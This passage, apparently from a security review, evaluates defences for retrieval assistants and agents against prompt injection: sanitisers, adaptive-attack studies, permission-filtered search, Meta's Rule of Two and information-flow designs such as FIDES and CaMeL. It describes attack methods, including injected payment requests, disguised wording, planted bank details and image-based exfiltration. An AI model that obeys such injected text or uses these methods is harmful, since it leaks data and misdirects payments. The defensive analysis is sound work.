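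On AgentDojo, CommandSans reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 34.67 to 3.48 per cent. When there was no attack, the agent completed 77 per cent of its tasks with CommandSans and 69 per cent without it, so deletion did no visible harm. A classifier that blocked whole results stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 7 per cent of its tasks. These results are good evidence for deleting sentences rather than rejecting whole documents, at least against standard attacks.

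The advantage was smaller for computer code. On BIPIA's programming questions, the attack success rate fell only from 35.5 to 33 per cent. The tool removed the instruction to use some malicious code but left the code itself, and the model still used it.

The same gap affects planted falsehoods, which contain no instruction for a sanitiser to remove. In Zenity's bank details attack, a tool like this might have removed the order to ignore other search results, but the false account number would still have reached the model. The genuine details would then have been more likely to appear in the answer, but the false ones could still have appeared.

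Other tools divide up the text differently. *PISanitizer* (2025) removes tokens from long documents and can run on a user's own computer as well as at a company. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) removes whole sentences, without relying on formatting to show where an injection begins. *VIGIL* (2026) has a language model rewrite the descriptions of an agent's tools, keeping the facts about what each tool does and removing commands, recommendations and words of obligation. This rule could also remove a useful warning, such as one telling the agent to ask before deleting a file.

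### When attackers adapt to the defence

Most of the success rates so far come from fixed attacks, written without knowledge of the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, using attackers who knew the defence. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, used automated methods that improved an attack over many attempts, and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

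In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The table shows the results on AgentDojo for six defences that mark or filter text, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model. The attack columns give the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded. The adapted attacks were allowed up to 800 attempts at each scenario.

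| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI classifier | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard classifier | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| Prompt Guard classifier | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Google's Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |

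PIGuard did best, but the agent completed only about half as many harmless tasks with it as with no defence. Spotlighting preserved the agent's usefulness but gave almost no protection. In the scenarios where the automated attack succeeded, it typically needed 13 to 46 attempts.

The test favoured the attacker because the automated attack received the classifier's score and verdict after each attempt, while an outsider who emails a company normally gets no reply. But an attacker can practise on a copy of a widely sold product, as Zenity's researchers did with Copilot, so the results are more worrying for popular products than for a filter that one company built and kept private.

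The results also depended on the main model. With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, but adapted attacks succeeded in 75 per cent of scenarios without a defence, 49 per cent with PIGuard and 47 per cent with spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expected more attempts to raise these rates. Still, the drop from 75 to 47 per cent suggests that a weak defence can help protect a model that is already fairly resistant.

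Defenders have responded partly by testing more severely. Das and colleagues gave expert attackers the source code of an email agent protected by CommandSans and, after each attempt, showed them which words it had deleted. Attacks succeeded 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with 34.4 per cent without the tool. The attackers got through in two ways. They disguised the spelling of important words, which Das and colleagues countered by retraining the model, and they phrased an order as a general rule that others had to follow. The second method worked only once in 360 attempts, but a tool that looks for instructions has no obvious way to stop it.

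That test was narrower than the one by Nasr and colleagues because it covered a single email scenario. Guo and Wei also tested adapted prompts on 2,350 real web pages. With all their defences on, the success rate rose only from 4.3 to 5.4 per cent, but they used a prepared set of prompts, which is easier to withstand than an attacker who keeps revising. Liu tested the 2026 classifiers only with fixed attacks and calls the detection rates upper bounds. It remains unclear whether the newest tools would withstand the repeatedly revised attacks that defeated the older ones.

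The other response has been to expect less of filters. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers. David C advises companies to put most of their effort into limiting what a model can do if an injection succeeds, and to log failed tool calls, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack and may leave traces in the process.

### Testing defences during software builds

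Developers often change prompts and models, and any change can weaken a defence that used to work. Wilson (2025) studied one ATLAS mitigation, the guidelines that a developer gives a model, in *Automating Generative AI Guidelines*, written for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Wilson concluded that automated tests, run when software is put together for release, can measure how well these guidelines resist prompt injection.

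Developers can run a set of attacks against each new version and hold back the release if too many succeed. The description of a talk in SANS's *SEC536* recommends using attack results this way, but warns that models behave inconsistently, the tests raise false alarms and running them for many products takes effort.

Because the assistant behaves inconsistently, running each attack once is not enough. An attack that works 2 per cent of the time will probably be missed in a single run, but 100 independent runs have an 87 per cent chance of catching it at least once. Such tests are useful for checking whether a recent change made the assistant worse. They are poor evidence that it is secure, because they use fixed attacks, which made the defences tested by Nasr and colleagues look stronger than they were.

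### Questions that contain nothing to remove

Input sanitisation can stop only the cruder attempts to discover a retrieval database, in which the attacker tells the model to repeat everything it has retrieved. It does little against someone who learns about the database by asking ordinary questions, because these contain no hidden text or injected instructions for a classifier to flag or a cleaning tool to delete.

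Filtering the output helps more. Before the user sees an answer, software can remove passwords and internal file names, or block long passages copied word for word from a document. That would hinder attacks that extract the original text, but it would not stop RAGCrawler, which gathered facts from many documents but almost none of their wording. It also would not prevent a membership inference attack, which needs only correct answers to ordinary questions.

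Query limits slow down anyone who wants the whole collection. With a limit of 50 queries a day, an attacker who needs 1,000 would take 20 days, which gives the company time to notice. But SNAPRAG recovered half of one test collection with 208 queries, which would take just over four days under that limit, and an attacker with several accounts would be faster. A membership test on one document takes as few as five queries, so a limit low enough to prevent it would also prevent normal work.

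Slides from a 2025 USENIX conference include query pattern analysis and output checks among the controls for a secure RAG system. The slides give no measurements, and the similar proposal from Yao and colleagues is also untested. A limit or a pattern check does not stop an indirect injection, because the attacker only sends an email and the employee asks the question.

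## What can access controls stop?

Access controls can stop an assistant from showing a document to someone who isn't authorised to read it, however that person words the request. They can also stop a manipulated model from sending files outside the company or redirecting a payment. They are more reliable than input sanitisation because the check runs in ordinary software, which the text of a prompt can't alter. But they can't determine whether a document is trustworthy, and the strictest controls prevent an agent from finishing many ordinary tasks.

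### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has more rights than the person it is working for and mistakenly uses them on that person's behalf. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler (a program that translates source code) that had permission to write to a system folder. A user without that permission told the compiler to save output to the billing file in that folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

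An assistant can make the same mistake if a company gives it one powerful account for everybody's questions. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), a user asks an agent to show all employees' salaries. If $R$ is the set of permitted pairings between people or programs and resources, the danger arises when

$$(\text{user}, \text{HR database}) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (\text{agent}, \text{HR database}) \in R$$

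The agent has access to the salaries because it does administrative work in the database. If it answers a user's question about them, the user learns the salaries without any hacking or clever wording.

With prompt injection, an outsider can exploit a deputy without having an account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes one such attack. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user only asked for a summary. The payment system accepts the order because the finance agent has a valid credential. It can check the caller's identity, but it can't detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

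These two cases need different remedies. If the assistant searches with the rights of whoever is asking, the salary request fails. MITRE lists this measure for agents that serve a single user. The measure helps much less with the invoice, because the user may well have the right to make payments. EchoLeak also stayed within the employee's own permissions.

### Permissions on retrieved documents

A similarity score takes no account of who may read a passage. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the missing condition into the definition of a search. For a query $q$ from user $u$, the system should return only

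$$\{d \in D : \text{relevance}(q, d) > \theta \ \text{ and } \ P(u, d) = \text{permit}\}$$

where $D$ is the collection, $\theta$ is the minimum relevance and $P$ is the access policy. To apply the policy, the indexing software has to copy each file's permissions along with its text and attach them to every piece. The application also has to pass the user's identity through to the search.

Arceo and Narsing tested a permission check on 300 invented documents belonging to finance, engineering and legal departments that shared one system. They sent 300 questions from users in one department about another's documents. Without the check, 98 to 100 per cent of the questions returned at least one forbidden passage, and with it none did. They also tried 90 prompt injections. Between 62 and 80 per cent retrieved another department's documents without the check, and none did with it. The model's resistance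 to injection made no difference with the check in place, because the forbidden text never reached the prompt.

The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took several seconds to write its answer. The check has to run on the company's server. A check in the program on the user's computer also prevented every leak in the test, but someone could skip it by tampering with that program.

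A supplier with many customers can go further and give each customer a separate index. A faulty filter then can't return another customer's passages, because the search never touches them. This works less well inside one company, where departments share many documents. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, point out that with an index for each role, a document that ten roles may read is stored ten times. They instead propose grouping documents by the exact set of roles allowed to read them, and duplicating only as many groups as the storage limit allows. For users who can read most of the collection, they found that searching one shared index with a filter took less computation.

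*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) combines the methods in its worked example of an insurance company. The permissions attached to each piece control most searches, another filter checks the results, and the most sensitive class of documents has its own index.

These measures protect only the route through the assistant. Anyone who can connect directly to the vector database can bypass them, as on the exposed servers described earlier. The database therefore needs its own logins and a private network. The application's login also needs protection, because it usually gives access to the whole collection.

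### Filtering before or after the search

Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents of one passage each, and a user is allowed to read 200 of them. The system selects the three passages nearest to the user's question, but the user isn't allowed to read any of the three.

If the system filters after the search, it finds those three, removes them and gives the model nothing. The user gets no answer, even if one of the 200 permitted documents contains it. If the system filters first, it searches only the 200 and returns the nearest three. In a large index, the database usually applies the permission test as it searches instead of listing the permitted documents beforehand, but the aim is the same.

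The empty result would be common. If permissions had nothing to do with a document's subject, the chance that the three nearest were all forbidden would be

$$\frac{800}{1000} \times \frac{799}{999} \times \frac{798}{998} \approx 0.51$$

or about half of all questions. The real figure depends on how often people ask about matters outside their own work.

An empty result can also reveal that hidden documents exist. If an employee gets three passages for most questions but none for a question about closing the Leeds office, the gap suggests that the company is hiding documents on the subject. A notice that three results were withheld would confirm it. The employee can then use the permission check for retrieval database discovery. Filtering by permission before the search avoids this, because the number of passages returned no longer depends on the hidden documents.

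Developers who filter afterwards often fetch extra passages to make up for the ones they will discard. Han and colleagues calculate how many from the ratio of all documents in the index to those the user may read:

$$\lambda = \left\lceil \frac{1000}{200} \right\rceil = 5$$

The system should therefore examine about 15 passages to end up with three. This is only an average. For a question about a confidential project, the nearest 50 passages might all be forbidden. Arceo and Narsing fetched five times as many passages as they needed and measured how many of the five correct ones remained.

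| Passages in the collection | Correct passages returned when filtering afterwards |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 0.2% |

The method let no forbidden passage through at any collection size, but it became nearly useless in a large collection. Databases that filtered during the search showed no such decline. These tests were synthetic, so the decline may be gentler in a real company.

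Late filtering is also riskier if something breaks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* considers it insufficient alone because the database has already returned the forbidden passage, and only the filter keeps it from the model. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences for retrieval systems, also concludes that early checks are much safer. It cites an experiment in which moving the check into the database cut leaks between customers from 0.2 per cent to zero over 1,000 queries, but a difference of two leaks could be chance. A better argument for early checks is that a rule inside the database applies to every query, including one from a part of the application where a programmer forgot to add the filter.

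### Stale permissions and over-shared files

The index holds a copy of each file's permissions, and the copy can be out of date. If the software updates the copy every night, an employee who leaves the personnel department at nine in the morning can search that department's files for the rest of the day. Changes can also be slow to apply. If a department has 10,000 documents split into 20 pieces each, one policy change means rewriting 200,000 records.

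Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, attribute such problems to the practice of storing vectors and permissions in separate systems. They put both in a single PostgreSQL database, and in a test with 50,000 documents the two always matched. But people change permissions on the shared drive, so the permissions in the database can still be out of date. For the most sensitive files, the application can check the permissions on the drive before passing a passage to the model, though this slows the answer.

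A user's permissions can also change during a conversation. Arceo and Narsing warn that chat applications keep text retrieved in earlier turns without checking again whether the user may see it. An agent might work on one task for hours, and a check at the start would miss any later change in permissions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends that such a change interrupt the agent.

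Access controls don't protect over-shared files, because the software follows the permissions correctly but the permissions are wrong. Suppose somebody accidentally shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company five years ago. Until now, an employee had to know where it was to open it. Once the file is indexed, the assistant will retrieve it when any employee asks about pay, and every check will pass. The company has to look for such files itself, ideally by reviewing widely shared folders before indexing them.

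Many people may have a good reason to read a technical handbook, but few of them should have the administrator's password that somebody pasted into it. The company should remove passwords and keys from documents before indexing them, and change any that it has already indexed.

Accurate permissions also confine the probing attacks that sanitisation could not stop to documents the attacker's account may already open.

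### Limiting what an agent can do

Least privilege means giving a program only the rights its task requires. An assistant that answers questions about leave needs to read the leave policies but doesn't need to send email. An agent that summarises invoices should not be able to pay them, and the same limit should apply to any agent it calls.

Access controls need to limit how an agent uses its tools as well as which tools it has. An agent that handles refunds must be able to issue them, and an attacker may try to have one sent to the wrong account. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three popular toolkits for building agents (LangChain, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit). All three let a developer choose which tools the model can call, but by default none checked the details of each call, such as the account or amount, against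 a list of what the company permits.

Mellafe Zuvic then fed LangChain a fixed model output that replaced a merchant's payout account with an attacker's, and the toolkit made the change on a mock payment system. ScopeGate, a checking program Mellafe Zuvic wrote, refused the identical call because the account was not on the approved list. It also blocked 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could see why earlier calls had failed. An early version accepted an amount set to "not a number", so such checks need testing like any other software. The approved list must also come from people, since an attacker could corrupt a list that the model helped to write.

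Defenders can also restrict how data leaves a system. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists data-theft attacks on more than a dozen products and reports that vendors nearly always fixed them by closing the outgoing route. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests letting an agent open only web addresses that came from a trusted source and write only to trusted recipients. Weaker limits have failed. Radware got past them with ready-made addresses, and EchoLeak did so by sending data through an approved Microsoft service.

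### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make an agent fetch the private data and send it out. If any one of the three is missing, the attacker can't complete that theft. Willison particularly warns people who connect tools from different vendors, because no single vendor can then see that the combination is dangerous.

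Meta turned this into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's outgoing channel, so the rule also covers an agent that an attacker tricks into deleting files. Meta gives an example of each permitted pair.

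| Properties kept | Meta's example | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's details | Booking or paying without the user's confirmation |
| A and C | A research assistant that browses and fills in forms | The user's saved logins and most private data |
| B and C | A coding agent that changes internal systems | Material from authors the company doesn't trust |

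The company assistant described earlier reads email from outsiders and searches confidential files, so it has A and B. In its basic form, it only replies on the screen and seems to obey the rule. But if the chat window loads images automatically, a reply can carry data out, which gives the assistant C as well. Anyone applying the rule therefore has to consider the whole application as well as the model's tools. The company could turn off automatic image loading or exclude outside email from the index.

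The rule is easy to apply and doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack. An agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then permanently losing its outside connection before it opens internal systems. But an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. If hijacked, an agent with no access to private data could still post spam. Meta lists spam, excessive privileges and misinformation in answers among the problems that the rule does not solve, and treats the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

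### Tracking where data came from

Some tasks need all three abilities. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, let an agent keep all three but control how data moves between them. Both use two models, an arrangement Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans the work and calls the tools, and does not normally read untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools reads that text instead.

In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, the planning model writes a short program from the user's request. Separate software runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks a policy before every tool call. An instruction in an email can't add a step to the program, because the plan does not depend on what the tools return. For the same reason, the agent can't change its plan when an email contains legitimate but unexpected information.

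FIDES comes from Microsoft. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to every piece of data: whether it is trusted, and who may read it. Anything the agent makes from several pieces takes on the strictest labels among them. It is untrusted if any source was untrusted, and its permitted readers are those who may read every source. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one file and Ben, Chloe and Dev another, a summary of both has the readers

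$$\{\text{Ana, Ben, Chloe}\} \cap \{\text{Ben, Chloe, Dev}\} = \{\text{Ben, Chloe}\}$$

Suppose a user asks FIDES to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague.

1. The planning model calls the email tool.
2. The software puts the text of the emails in a variable (a named container) and shows the planning model only the name.
3. The planning model asks the quarantined model to summarise the contents. The software puts the summary in another variable and labels it untrusted.
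4. The planning model calls the messaging tool, with the colleague as recipient and the second variable as the message.
5. The software checks that no untrusted text influenced the decision to send, then fills in the summary and sends it.

If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the planning model never receives it, and the quarantined model can't forward anything.

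Sometimes the planning model's next step depends on what an email says. The model can open the variable that holds the email, but from then on the software treats its decisions as untrusted and blocks consequential actions, such as payments. It can also send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the email requests a meeting. An attacker may be able to falsify the answer, but a yes or no is too short to contain a new instruction.

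If the labels and policies are right, untrusted text can't trigger an action the policies forbid, whichever model the agent uses. In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections worked against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES, once Costa and colleagues had removed three cases the benchmark had scored wrongly. With the policy checks turned off, 21 injections worked against FIDES, so the variables alone did not stop every attack.

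FIDES's guarantee covers data that the agent copies or summarises, but not everything an observer might infer. If an agent sends a routine message only when a secret file mentions redundancies, anyone who sees the message arrive learns something about the file. FIDES also assumes that the user and the tools are trustworthy, so it does not protect against a malicious tool.

Two successors appeared in 2026. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, PRUDENTIA, which is built on FIDES. It gives the planning model information about the labels and policies, so that the model can look for a plan the software will allow.

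*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapted the approach to agents that use a web browser. A shop's page may contain the shop's own text, a stranger's review and the customer's card details, which need different labels. In SPIDES, the site's owner labels each part of the page, and the software hides untrusted and private parts until the agent asks for them. Data can go beyond its permitted readers only if the user approves the transfer or no untrusted text influenced it.

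### The cost in completed tasks

These designs stop attacks by refusing actions, including some that the user wanted. The table gives the share of harmless tasks that agents completed. The two GPT-4o figures are averages over AgentDojo's four settings: office work, travel, banking and Slack.

| Design | Test | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 84% | 152 |
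| FIDES, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 50% | 0 |
| CaMeL, adapted version | AgentDojo | 30% (29 of 97) | 0 of 629 |
| PRUDENTIA, o3-mini | AgentDojo, no human approvals | 59% | 0 |
| SPIDES, five newer models | Browser tasks, with human approvals | 67–86% | 0 |

The rows come from tests with different models and conditions, so they can't be used to rank the designs. The CaMeL result comes from *SecureClaw* (2026), which ran CaMeL through an adapter to compare it with its own system, which completed 59 of the 97 tasks. CaMeL may have completed fewer tasks because of the adapter.

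How much access controls reduce an agent's ability to complete tasks depends heavily on the work. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent had to read untrusted data before it could choose its next step. Only 5 per cent of the office tasks required this, compared with 44 per cent of the banking tasks, many of which involved following instructions in a file. Agents whose work depends on following instructions in documents lose the most when a rule forbids it. Better models reduce the loss because they make fewer mistakes with the variables. In the travel setting, FIDES completed 41 per cent of tasks with GPT-4o and 68 per cent with o1, a reasoning model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found a similar trend when it extended CaMeL to groups of agents, where the strongest models generally lost least.

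Strict labels also spread, a problem called label creep. Once an agent has read a confidential file, everything it writes afterwards may count as confidential, and so may the work of any agent it talks to. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using groups of agents that shared tasks of 20 tool calls. Direct links between agents slowed the spread, because messages no longer passed through agents that didn't need them. Dividing the work among more agents also helped, but it gave the company more links to monitor. If every agent can talk to every other, five agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. No layout prevented label creep entirely, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need safe ways to relax a label.

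Kolluri and colleagues argue that these designs look worse than they are because they are usually compared with an unprotected agent that acts freely, whereas many real agents already ask a person to approve each consequential action. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed these approvals completed only 24 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks without asking a person, compared with 50 per cent for FIDES and 59 per cent for PRUDENTIA. This is a strong argument for companies that already require approvals, but it will persuade fewer of those that let agents run unattended and accept the risk.

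The SPIDES results are the most encouraging, partly because Zverev and colleagues let the attacker dictate the output of any model that had read the attacker's text, which is a severe test. With two of the five models, SPIDES completed more tasks than any of the alternatives, including an unprotected agent. But the researchers built the 28 test websites themselves and labelled every part correctly. Real site owners would have to label pages that change constantly, and a wrong label could expose the data it was meant to protect.

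### Why approvals wear out

SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 human approvals per completed task, so a person who gave it 20 tasks a day would see about 37 requests. If one request in a thousand came from an attacker, that person would see one about every 27 working days. Kolluri and colleagues call the likely result confirmation fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them. Their experiments and those on SPIDES assumed a person who always decides correctly, so the zero attack rates don't account for human error.

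PRUDENTIA reduces approval requests by letting the user approve a source instead of each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once, and the agent does all ten. With o4-mini, this and the better planning cut the approvals needed across AgentDojo from 36.8 to 19.2, while the share of tasks completed fell slightly, from 75.7 to 73.2 per cent. Users should pay more attention to each request when there are fewer of them. But one mistaken approval then covers everything in the email, including any hidden text the user can't see, so the approval screen should show exactly what the model will read.

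### When the user may read the planted document

Permission checks don't stop malicious instructions in an outsider's email if the email is addressed to the person asking the question. That person is authorised to retrieve the email, so the instructions reach the model. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* makes this point about documents with a low security classification, which almost anyone is allowed to retrieve and an attacker may find easy to plant.

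Restrictions on tools limit what the model can do, but its answer can still be false. In the FIDES example, an email could make the quarantined model write an empty summary, and the software would deliver it as requested. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require the contents of a message to be trusted too. The agent could then no longer do its task of sending summaries of outsiders' emails.

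Zenity's bank details attack worked by deceiving the user. The employee was allowed to read the email and make the payment, and Copilot only had to display the wrong account number. A control in the payment system would be more useful than one in the assistant. If the company pays only accounts that someone has verified with the supplier by telephone, the false number does no damage, whether it came from an AI or a forged letter.

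### Designing for a model that will be fooled

OWASP's 2026 advice, as quoted by Help Net Security, is to build the system so that "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing important breaks". According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP wants developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and where its output can go. A developer who accepts this would start with the worst action an agent could take and work backwards from it before asking how well the model resists injection.

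The objection is that an agent is useful largely because it can read anything and act on it. A company that removes one of those abilities, or requires approval at every step, may end up with a slower version of the software it already had. The fall from 84 to 50 per cent with FIDES shows that the loss of usefulness is real. Meta concedes that its rule is a poor fit for some sought-after uses, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions.

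The objection is weak for an assistant that mostly answers questions. Searching with the user's own permissions still returns everything the user is entitled to see, and few people would miss automatic images from unknown websites. The objection is much stronger for an agent that reads suppliers' emails and pays their invoices, because that job requires it to read untrusted text, use sensitive systems and take action. The company can still cap payment amounts and restrict payments to verified accounts, so that the agent pays routine invoices and refers new suppliers to a person.
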